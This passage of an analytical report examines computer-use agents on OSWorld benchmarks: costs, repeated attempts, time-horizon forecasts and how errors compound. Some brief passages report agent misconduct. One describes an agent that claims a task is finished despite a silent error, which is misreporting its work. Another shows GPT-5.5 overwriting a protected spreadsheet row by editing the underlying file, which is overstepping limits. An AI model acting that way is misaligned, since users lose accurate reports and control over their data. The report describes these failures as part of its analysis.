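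The judge's real mistakes came partly from misreading the screen. In one photo-editing task, the model that wrote the descriptions recorded a setting of −17 as 17. The judge also tended to prefer attempts with more to describe. When a user wanted to hide rows containing "N/A", the agent in one attempt hid them with code, checked the result and stopped. The judge preferred another attempt, in which the agent wrongly decided that its code had failed and carried on by hand.

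Going from one attempt to ten is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.2 points, or 0.10 in log-odds. The Claude Opus 4.8 figures for longer reasoning give 0.09 per doubling. The two experiments used different models, but in both, much more computation brought a modest gain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a better model, scored 72.1% in March 2026 without repeated attempts. The mixed group of ten attempts had reached about the same score in December 2025, so repetition had given its users a lead of roughly three months.

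Repeated attempts could raise scores more on OSWorld 2.0 because agents still fail most of its tasks. But a judge has to compare attempts that run to hundreds of actions, and errors are harder to spot. StateAct's final checker had a similar job and passed most imperfect results.

### Actions that can't be undone

The method requires every attempt to start from the same state and not affect the others. For a spreadsheet task, the tester can run ten attempts in separate copies of a virtual machine, then keep one copy and discard the other nine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that the method fails when attempts share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. Ten attempts to pay an invoice could make ten payments before the judge chose among them.

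One way around this is to stop each attempt just before the irreversible step. Ten agents could each prepare the payment form, a judge could pick the best draft, and one agent could submit it. Each agent must still recognise which step is irreversible, and some errors, such as a rejected account number, appear only after submission. Preparation can also have side effects. If ten agents each try to hold a seat on the same flight, there may be none left for the last one.

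Developers currently rely on users to confirm important actions. The Qwen team's browser extension, for instance, asks before consequential operations when it buys and sets up a cloud computer. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra can continue with sensible assumptions when a user doesn't answer a question, but waits for input on consequential decisions. These pauses prevent some serious mistakes, but they mean the agent isn't working unsupervised.

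### How long a task takes

In 2025, even a single attempt was often too slow to be useful. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. In the paper's tests on 37 OSWorld tasks, the Agent S2 harness spent 75% to 94% of its time planning and reviewing its own actions, and only a few percent taking screenshots and carrying out clicks.

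Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the harness sent the model the whole history at every step. An attempt with twice as many steps therefore took more than twice as long. Abhyankar and colleagues also wrote out an efficient route for each of the 369 tasks, and the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Batching actions saves so much time because many of them don't require a new look at the screen. For spreadsheet tasks, the efficient route averaged 13.6 actions, but a person needed to look at the screen only about six times.

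Simpler harnesses brought quick improvements. With GPT-5 as the model, moving from Agent S2 to Agent S3 cut the average time per task from 39 minutes to 15, mainly because S3 dropped the separate planning layer. The score rose from 48.8% to 62.6%.

The 2026 figures come from much longer tasks. In OpenAI's simulations on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored lower, took about 75. The median workflow in the full benchmark takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. Agents can now be faster than people on such work, but this comparison overstates their advantage because they leave many workflows incomplete. Someone who has to find and repair an error may lose most of the time saved.

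Repeated attempts can run in parallel, so ten attempts don't have to take ten times as long as one, but the extra computing cost is harder to avoid. In the Agent S3 experiment, describing and judging the attempts added about 11 minutes per task.

### What a completed task costs

One attempt with Agent S3 and GPT-5 cost $0.72. Ten attempts with descriptions and a judge cost between $7 and $8, depending on how one adds up the published figures for the descriptions. The ten-attempt method scored 7.3 points higher, so each additional completed task cost roughly $100.

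Costs on OSWorld 2.0 are much higher. The first two columns below are the benchmark team's figures from June 2026, and the third is the cost divided by the completion rate.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
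| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |

Claude Opus 4.8 cost $38.80 more per attempt than Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 more workflows per hundred attempts, so each additional completed workflow cost about $1,600. MiniMax M3 has a low price per attempt, but its user would have to search through about 22 attempts to find one complete result.

Most of the $25.50 must have paid for input rather than reasoning, as the model repeatedly read screenshots and its own history. GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per task, which would cost less than $2 even at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million. A harness can therefore save more by sending less of this input than by limiting the model's reasoning. Inside StateAct, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 cost only about $29 per completed workflow.

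Short browser tasks already cost little. In a June 2026 table from Stagehand (2026), which makes browser-automation software, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks at $0.52 each, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 83.3% at $0.45. Fable 5 cost only seven cents more per task but took almost six minutes longer, averaging 530 seconds compared with 185 for Opus 4.8. Browser Use, another company, reports that Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 browser tasks and averaged nearly seven minutes per task, with four attempts reaching the 30-minute limit.

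### What falling prices change

Raising the step limit is a one-time gain because it stops helping once agents have enough steps to finish. Longer reasoning and more attempts can keep producing gains, but each equal gain requires another doubling of computation. On a fixed budget, progress from these two sources is limited by how fast the cost of running an agent falls.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for Fable 5.1, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. At 1.3 points per doubling, that adds about 0.4 points on OSWorld-Verified.

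The cost of reaching a given score can fall much faster, because newer models need less computation or cost less to run. According to the blog post *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026), Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 at about a third of the cost. A user could spend the savings on more reasoning or more attempts, but most of the benefit comes from the newer model.

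Claude Opus 5 gained 0.57 in log-odds over Claude Opus 4.8 in binary completion on OSWorld 2.0. If each doubling of inference compute adds 0.10 in log-odds, matching that gain with inference compute alone would take about 50 times as much. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggests a higher return of 0.21 per doubling, which would lower the multiple to six or seven. That return is probably too high, since it includes the advantage of a better model.

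If running costs halved over the next year and developers spent the whole saving on more computation per task, Claude Fable 5.1's score would rise at these rates from 41.7% to between 44% and 47%. Adding this gain to a trend line through past records would count the effect of rising budgets twice, because developers usually report results at or near the highest effort setting, and step limits have grown from 15 to 500 since 2024. If those budgets stopped growing, record scores would rise somewhat more slowly. Cheaper computation would still help ordinary users, who could then afford the settings that produced the records.

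## What trend lines predict and how past forecasts fared

Record scores reflect the combined effects of repaired tasks, harnesses, training, stronger base models and larger run-time budgets, and a trend line projects that combined effect forward. The simplest trend line, a straight line through percentages, soon passes 100%. On Yutori's list, the best score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 53.1% in late July 2025 to 90.2% a year later. Another year at that rate would take it to 127%.

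A straight line in log-odds gives 98.7% instead, which is at least possible. But even if that forecast were correct, it would be little help in judging whether an agent can do a two-hour job, since the median task on that test takes a person about two minutes. METR's time horizon avoids both problems by measuring ability by task length, which has no upper limit.

### The time-horizon model

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then makes six attempts per task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

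P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon, β is the slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a percentage. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed this often:

| Human working time | Chance of success |
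|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

At this slope, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time is a fifth of the length it completes 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works, and the 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who know little about the project, as a new hire would, so a regular employee would often be faster.

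METR also excludes work that can be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. OSWorld 2.0 suits the model in this respect because it excludes workflows that are long only through repetition.

### Computer use compared with software in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time-horizon model from software to other kinds of work, using published scores on nine benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks. On software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best AI models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate.

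These figures are consistent with each other. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years (six doublings). One-fiftieth of a 100-minute horizon is about two minutes, roughly the length of a median OSWorld task.

The estimate for OSWorld is one of the weakest in the study. METR took the human times from demonstrations in the original OSWorld paper and lengthened them by 38%, because people had completed only 72.36% of the tasks. It had only overall scores, not results for each task, so it couldn't measure the slope and assumed 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. This shortcut overstated how fast horizons grew when METR tested it on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a much steeper slope.

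The agents' scores came from a public leaderboard whose entries used many harnesses. METR suggested that poor tools, especially inaccurate clicking, might explain the short horizons. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of the page, so inaccurate clicking was probably not the only reason.

METR also warned that it had little data on other domains with such short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether computer use would catch up or stagnate. Not every domain was improving quickly; METR estimated a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

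### A rough estimate for 2026

METR's formula can also be applied to OSWorld 2.0. The estimates below, including the projections to December 2027, are back-of-the-envelope calculations and not METR's own results. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of workflows with a median length of 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Odds of 20.6 to 79.4 give log-odds of −1.35.
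2. Dividing by the assumed slope of 0.6 shows that the median workflow is 2.25 doublings longer than the agent's horizon.
3. Halving 96 minutes 2.25 times gives a horizon of about 20 minutes.

The slope matters a great deal. A slope of 0.3 would give a horizon of about four minutes, and a slope of 1.0 would give about 38. *OSWORLD 2.0* allows a rough check, because it breaks down some models' completion rates by the length of the workflow:

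| Human working time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fitting the curve to these groups, assuming a typical length for each, gives slopes of about 0.6 for GPT-5.5, 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each slope could be wrong by 0.5 or more because there are so few successes. METR's value of 0.6 is therefore plausible, but the data don't rule out 0.5 or 0.3.

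The estimate also treats every workflow as if it had the median length. Spreading the workflows over the five groups lowers the horizon from 20 minutes to about 15. Because 20.6% is only about 22 workflows, sampling error alone would allow a horizon between 12 and 34 minutes.

Results on the older test, OSWorld-Verified, imply a similar horizon for Claude Opus 4.8. The model scored 83.5%, and the median task takes about 2.8 minutes after METR's correction for human failures. With a slope of 0.6, that implies a horizon of 18 minutes. For newer models, the two tests lead to different estimates because scores on OSWorld-Verified are close to the maximum. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% on that test implies a horizon of 22 minutes, while its result on OSWorld 2.0 implies about 50 minutes.

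Partial scores can't be used in this formula, because P is the chance of completing the whole task. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% would wrongly give a horizon of two hours, six times the estimate from completed workflows. OpenAI's partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra would give almost five hours. OpenAI hasn't given a binary score for that model, so the formula can't estimate its horizon.

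### Newer scores and the changed test

Binary scores published since June give longer horizons. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, reproduces Anthropic's results for three models on the August release of OSWorld 2.0. The other scores come from the benchmark team, Snorkel AI and Meta.

| Model | Binary completion | Horizon, slope 0.3 | Horizon, slope 0.6 | Horizon, slope 1.0 |
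|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark team | 20.6% | 4 min | 20 min | 38 min |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 16 min | 39 min | 56 min |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta, August release | 32.0% | 17 min | 40 min | 57 min |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, August release | 36.1% | 26 min | 50 min | 65 min |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic, August release | 39.6% | 36 min | 59 min | 72 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, August release | 41.7% | 44 min | 65 min | 76 min |

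Claude Opus 5 appears twice, with a horizon of 39 minutes in one run and 59 in the other. The horizons may differ because the August release is easier. Anthropic's partial scores are consistent with this. Opus 5 scored 75.4% on the August release, compared with 70.6% in the company's earlier results on Steel's list, and Fable 5 scored 72.9%, compared with 66.1%.

If the changed conditions helped Fable 5.1 as much as they seem to have helped Opus 5, its horizon under the earlier conditions would be about 43 minutes instead of 65. This adjustment is crude because Snorkel AI ran one of the two Opus 5 tests and Anthropic ran the other, but it gives a more cautious estimate for the best agents in early September 2026.

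A trend line from Opus 4.8's 20 minutes in June to Fable 5.1's 65 minutes in September would greatly exaggerate the rate of progress, because the test changed and because Claude Fable 5 was already in use in June, although the benchmark team hadn't tested it. In Anthropic's runs on the August release, Fable 5's horizon was 50 minutes. An increase from 50 to 65 minutes in about three months is only 0.4 doublings, or one doubling every seven to eight months.

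That comparison also has a weakness, because the two models differ by only about six workflows. But Anthropic lists computer use among the areas where the Fable 5.1 generation improved most, so there was probably some real progress.

### Projections to December 2027

The table projects three starting points forward at three growth rates. A four-month doubling time matches METR's estimate for software since 2024, and a seven-month doubling time matches its record since 2019. A 12-month doubling time represents a slowdown, such as the one Whitfill and colleagues expect if computation grows half as fast. The percentages are the binary completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 that each horizon implies, assuming a slope of 0.6.

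| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, June 2026 | 7.5 hours (79%) | 2 hours (55%) | 57 minutes (39%) |
| 39 minutes, September 2026 | 8.7 hours (81%) | 2.9 hours (62%) | 1.5 hours (49%) |
| 65 minutes, September 2026 | 14.6 hours (87%) | 4.8 hours (72%) | 2.6 hours (60%) |

The slowest forecast from June already looks too low. It predicts a score of 39% in December 2027, but Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% on a changed version of the test in September 2026. Under the earlier conditions, Fable 5.1 would score about 33%, which is still more than halfway from 20.6% to 39% with 15 months left.

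The most optimistic forecasts go beyond what the benchmark can measure. No OSWorld 2.0 workflow takes longer than six hours, so an estimate of a 14.6-hour horizon would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

With a fixed slope, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of the score, so the projection is equivalent to a straight line in log-odds, expressed in hours. The horizon is useful because it lets a forecaster borrow growth rates from other kinds of work, where METR has much longer records.

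The slope affects the result as much as the growth rate does. If the horizon doubles every seven months starting from June, a slope of 0.3 gives a horizon of 25 minutes and a score of 36% by December 2027, while a slope of 1.0 gives 3.7 hours and 77%.

Past growth in computer-use horizons favours the faster rates. The estimated horizon rose from about two minutes in March 2025 to 20 minutes in June 2026, which is 3.3 doublings in 15 months, or one every four and a half months. But the two estimates come from different tests, and some of the gain came from better clicking, which can't improve as much again.

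Another forecast uses METR's two-year lag between software and computer-use horizons. If software horizons were around 100 minutes in spring 2025 and had been doubling every four months, they were about 20 minutes in mid-2024. Computer use reached 20 minutes in June 2026, again two years later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a software horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. If the lag stays the same, computer use will reach five hours around the end of 2027.

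That is close to the 4.8 hours in the table, but the agreement is partly luck. The two-year gap between the two kinds of work could change, and developers now train directly for computer use on a much larger scale than they did in 2024.

### How reliable are horizon trends?

In its model, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, it rose almost as METR assumes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

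This is a serious problem for the computer-use forecast because the estimated horizon rose from two minutes to 20 within the flat range, and a horizon of several hours would be outside it. If computer use follows the same pattern, the recent doubling time of four and a half months is too optimistic for 2027. Fithian studied software tasks, though, and office workflows may differ. In OSWorld 2.0, completion falls only gradually up to about two hours and then drops sharply, but the groups are too small to establish where the slope changes.

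METR doesn't claim that the model works in every domain. In its cross-domain study, the length of a video barely predicted how well models answered questions about it, so METR left video out of the main comparison. METR drops a benchmark when most models have slopes below 0.25, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimated slope on OSWorld 2.0 is barely above that limit.

METR notes an alternative curve from Toby Ord, which assumes an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work a task would take a human. Under that assumption, GPT-5.5's 13.0% completion rate would imply a horizon of 33 minutes, and the model should complete about 59% of workflows that take 25 minutes. It completed 24% of those under 45 minutes. The logistic curve fits OSWorld 2.0 better, probably because agents fail some short workflows for reasons unrelated to length.

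*OSWORLD 2.0* makes a related criticism. Yuan and colleagues expect horizon trends to carry over only partly to computer use, because many workflows that people find easy remain hard for agents. An agent may write a long script without trouble and still miss a moving button, and the time people take on a task doesn't capture this difference.

Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts and tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally changes the estimated horizons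 but not how fast they grow.

The rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

OSWorld 2.0's times are even rougher. Two annotators gave each workflow a range, such as "2–5 hours", and the benchmark team combined the midpoints. If the true times were all half as long, every horizon in the tables would halve. Agents would make up that difference in four months if horizons doubled every four months, or in a year if they doubled every 12 months.

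METR's own software tests are running out of difficult tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tests. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the tests include few very long tasks, and that METR has often had to estimate how long those tasks take people.

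In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remains exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker on work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

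Computer-use horizons are still far below 16 hours, so the warning about the old software set doesn't invalidate the starting points for computer-use forecasts. But it weakens the case for applying the latest software growth rates to computer use, because those rates depend on the least reliable measurements. The weaker results on judgement suggest that agents may become reliable at bookkeeping well before they become reliable at editing or design.

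METR has a reasonable reply to the objection that an exponential trend must eventually flatten. It compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. An S-shaped trend looks exponential until it starts to bend, so if you fit an S-curve before then, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue until December 2027.

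### What forecasters expected for 2025

Forecasts for the older OSWorld show how easily a change in the test or the harness can affect the result. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025, and 352 of the 421 participants answered the question on OSWorld. The best score when they answered was 24.5%, and their median forecast was 60%.

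Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The forecasters expected rapid progress but underestimated the corrected figure by 12.6 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, they predicted 73% of the gain.

Agent S3 reached the 72.6% with ten attempts per task, split between two models. When it used GPT-5 alone, the extra attempts added 7.3 points. The repair of OSWorld in July 2025 raised the scores of agents tested on both versions by an average of 2.7 points. Subtracting both gains from 72.6% leaves about 63%, close to the median forecast.

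The forecast was still wrong, because participants were predicting the best score and should have allowed for frameworks and repeated attempts. But that subtraction suggests they were better at predicting the progress of individual models than at predicting the methods teams would use to set a record.

Forecasters who predicted high OSWorld scores tended to treat the remaining problems as engineering that more work would solve. Those who predicted low scores thought the test required skill with images, which models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, since agents can do much of the test without using the graphical interface.

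Participants gave 80% ranges for OSWorld, and 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges contained the outcome, slightly more than the target of 80%. Epoch AI probably calculated this share using the earlier outcome figure of 66.3%, so it may be lower if the outcome is taken as 72.6%.

The survey underestimated progress on some benchmarks but not all. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the median forecast of 88% was too high, and the actual score was 80.9%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. Raising every forecast would therefore not make them all more accurate.

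*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. At the end of July, the leading agent, GTA1 with o3, had scored 45.2% on the original test and 53.1% on the repaired one. Even with the repair and a two-model framework, it was 12 points short of the prediction.

The best result passed 65% in early October, about three months later than forecast, and Agent S3 needed ten attempts at each task to reach that score. The forecast would have been off by more time if it had applied only to agents that try each task once.

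The project also predicted faster progress on other measures than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It still considers most of its descriptions accurate, including the prediction that computer-using assistants would struggle to become widely used.

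Neither forecast was off by much time. *AI 2027* was a few months too early, while CoAct-1 had already passed the survey's 60% by August 2025, with a score of 60.8%. A forecast for OSWorld 2.0 would need to define its terms much more precisely than these did. The outcome could depend more on whether the question counts the June or August release, one attempt or ten, and binary or partial completion than on several months of progress.

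### Forecasts that reach into 2026 and 2027

In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's software horizon for the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the older trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

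Less than two months later, Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, 12 hours in February would grow to more than 70 hours by December. METR's old set of tasks couldn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes, so grading the forecast more exactly would require the longer tasks in the new set.

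The AI Futures Project describes a much faster path for software. It calculates that if progress kept pace with the *AI 2027* scenario, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks about three working weeks long by the end of 2026. This is the scenario's pace, not the project's central forecast, which became slower during 2025. With a two-year lag, computer use wouldn't reach that level until the end of 2028, even if software reached it on schedule.

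METR wrote in July 2025 that exponential growth might extend horizons of seconds to minutes in some kinds of work to days or weeks within five years. The horizon for computer use was two minutes in March 2025, and it would have to double about every six months to reach 40 hours by July 2030. At that rate, it would have reached about 15 minutes in September 2026, well below the estimates of 39 to 65 minutes for the best agents that month.

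## What matching people on a benchmark says about unsupervised work

A one-hour horizon means that an agent fails half of all one-hour tasks, so users can't tell from longer horizons alone when they can stop watching. Developers often compare agents with people instead. By August 2026 the best agents scored 86% to 90% on OSWorld-Verified, whereas people had completed 72.36% of the original tasks. Those people were students using programs they had never seen, so the scores don't show that agents handle a desktop better than an office worker does.

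### Where the 72.36% came from

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task in the original test. The students had basic computer skills but didn't know the tasks or the programs. Their median time was 112 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI expects that they spent much of the extra time on the slow tasks learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. Under the same conditions, people completed about 88% of 100 WebArena tasks correctly, with a median time of 35 seconds.

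The students did about equally well on every type of software, from 70.5% on everyday programs such as the browser and the email client to 75.0% on operating-system tasks. The percentages for the five types of software match whole numbers of completed tasks, which add up to 267 out of 369. The human score therefore probably comes from one attempt per task, and its sampling error is a little over two points.

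Xie and colleagues don't analyse why the students failed the other 102 tasks, but unclear instructions are one likely reason. In one task, the user wants the first textbox on three slides aligned right, centre and left respectively. "Align" could refer to the text or the box, and "first textbox" is unclear on two of the slides, where several boxes form a group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. The reviewers noticed that people found fewer instructions ambiguous the better they knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code. An experienced office worker would probably guess right more often than a student new to the program.

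Some of the students' failures were due to faulty tasks. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks even after a major repair, and the students had worked on the original versions. If 10% of the original tasks were impossible, the students completed 80% of the rest, and if 20% were impossible, they completed 90%.

The best agent has already passed the human score by 18 points, so that score is not a ceiling. It also doesn't measure how well skilled workers do. People who use LibreOffice every day might well score above 90% on the repaired tasks, which would put them level with or ahead of the best agents.

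The date when agents overtook the students depends on which agents count. Agent S3 reached 72.6% on 11 December 2025, but it led by less than one task and needed ten attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell just short with 72.1% in March 2026, and the specialized model Holo3 scored 80.4% on 20 April. The agents also took a repaired version of the test, and the repairs had raised the scores of comparable agents by an average of 2.7 points, so April 2026 is the safer date.

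### What people's results on OSWorld 2.0 can and can't show

*OSWORLD 2.0* has better data on how long people take than on how well they do. Its annotators estimate that about 70% of the workflows take a skilled person more than an hour. Two people completed every workflow from start to finish to check that it was possible, and the team removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. But the main results don't include a human completion rate scored the same way as the agents'.

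People who weren't professionals in the relevant fields wrote roughly 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and the software itself. An accountant might finish a bookkeeping workflow much faster than they did, or object to the method the task requires.

A human score could turn out well below 100%. A careful worker who passed each of a workflow's 27 checkpoints 98% of the time would complete only 58% of the workflows, if the checkpoints were independent. Claude Fable 5.1's binary score of 41.7% may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, and any claim that agents have matched people on this test, or that they remain far behind, is a guess.

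Yuan and colleagues sorted the workflows by how long they take people and by the average partial score of five models. Of the workflows that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Of those that take less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard.

Judging by the percentages, this last group contains just nine workflows, one easy for agents and four hard, so the exact shares mean little and the examples are more informative. A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking and can see at a glance whether an image edit worked, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots struggles with both. A manager therefore can't assume that an agent will cope with a job just because a new employee would find it easy.

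### How errors add up over 318 actions

Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per workflow on OSWorld 2.0 when it sent them one at a time. If every action has to succeed and errors are independent, the earlier formula for clicks puts the chance of completing a workflow of that length at p³¹⁸, where p is the chance that one action succeeds. At 99% per action, that is about 4%. A 50% chance of completing the workflow requires about 99.8% per action, or one error in roughly 460 actions, and a 90% chance requires one error in about 3,000.

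Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the workflows under these conditions. If any mistake ruined a workflow, that would imply that 99.4% of its actions succeed, but only 86.3% of its clicks made progress on OSWorld-Pro. The model finishes some long workflows because it can recover from many of its mistakes.

If an agent has a chance e of making an error at each action, and notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))³¹⁸. The table uses e = 1%.

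| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing the workflow |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many, but agents devote only a small share of their activity to recovery and repair. A lack of errors to repair can't be the main reason, because Claude Opus 4.7 completes only 13.9% of tasks.

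Agents can get far in a video game where mistakes are visible and rarely fatal. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests of agents on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. The agent has to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

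At the hardest setting, where mistakes do more damage, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%. Top human players win an estimated 85%. The software and controls are the same at both settings, so the difference in results between them comes from how serious mistakes are. Mistakes in office work also vary in seriousness: a badly formatted draft can be fixed in the next version, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

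Silent errors make the outlook worse than the simple formula suggests. Suppose an agent types $84 into an expense form instead of $48. The form accepts the amount without a warning, so r is close to zero for this kind of error. The wrong figure then goes into the total and the email to the manager, so one slip can spoil several results, and the agent still reports that it has finished.

A second model that checks the work can miss most of these errors. StateAct's final checker approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, usually because it misread the documents in the same way the agent had.

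Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks, of which the top model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3%. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A reviewer can reject an unusable file in seconds, but may have to go through all the sources again to find one wrong detail in a finished-looking report.

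### Longer tasks fail more often, but not as the formula predicts

GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take people less than 45 minutes and 16.7% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes, a smaller drop than a constant error rate would produce. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular workflow. An agent may complete a two-hour job with clear records throughout and fail a 20-minute one that involves a moving window. This helps a company that wants to delegate work, because it can find out which of its own jobs the agent can handle. An average score is of limited use to the company, since 41.7% may be far too low or far too high for a given job.

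None of the models in this comparison completed a workflow longer than about two and a half hours. That group has only 17 workflows, and the comparison doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or the Fable models, so today's best agents may complete some of them. There is still no published basis for leaving an agent unsupervised on half a day's work.

### What goes wrong on long workflows

Yuan and colleagues read attempts by all the models they tested and found that the agents could usually click and write code well enough. The agents failed more often because they lost track of what the job required.

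One workflow concerns purchase orders. While the agent is reading a request, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers again. Agents tended to ignore the chat and keep following the old rules. GPT-5.5 edited the file behind the spreadsheet directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval.

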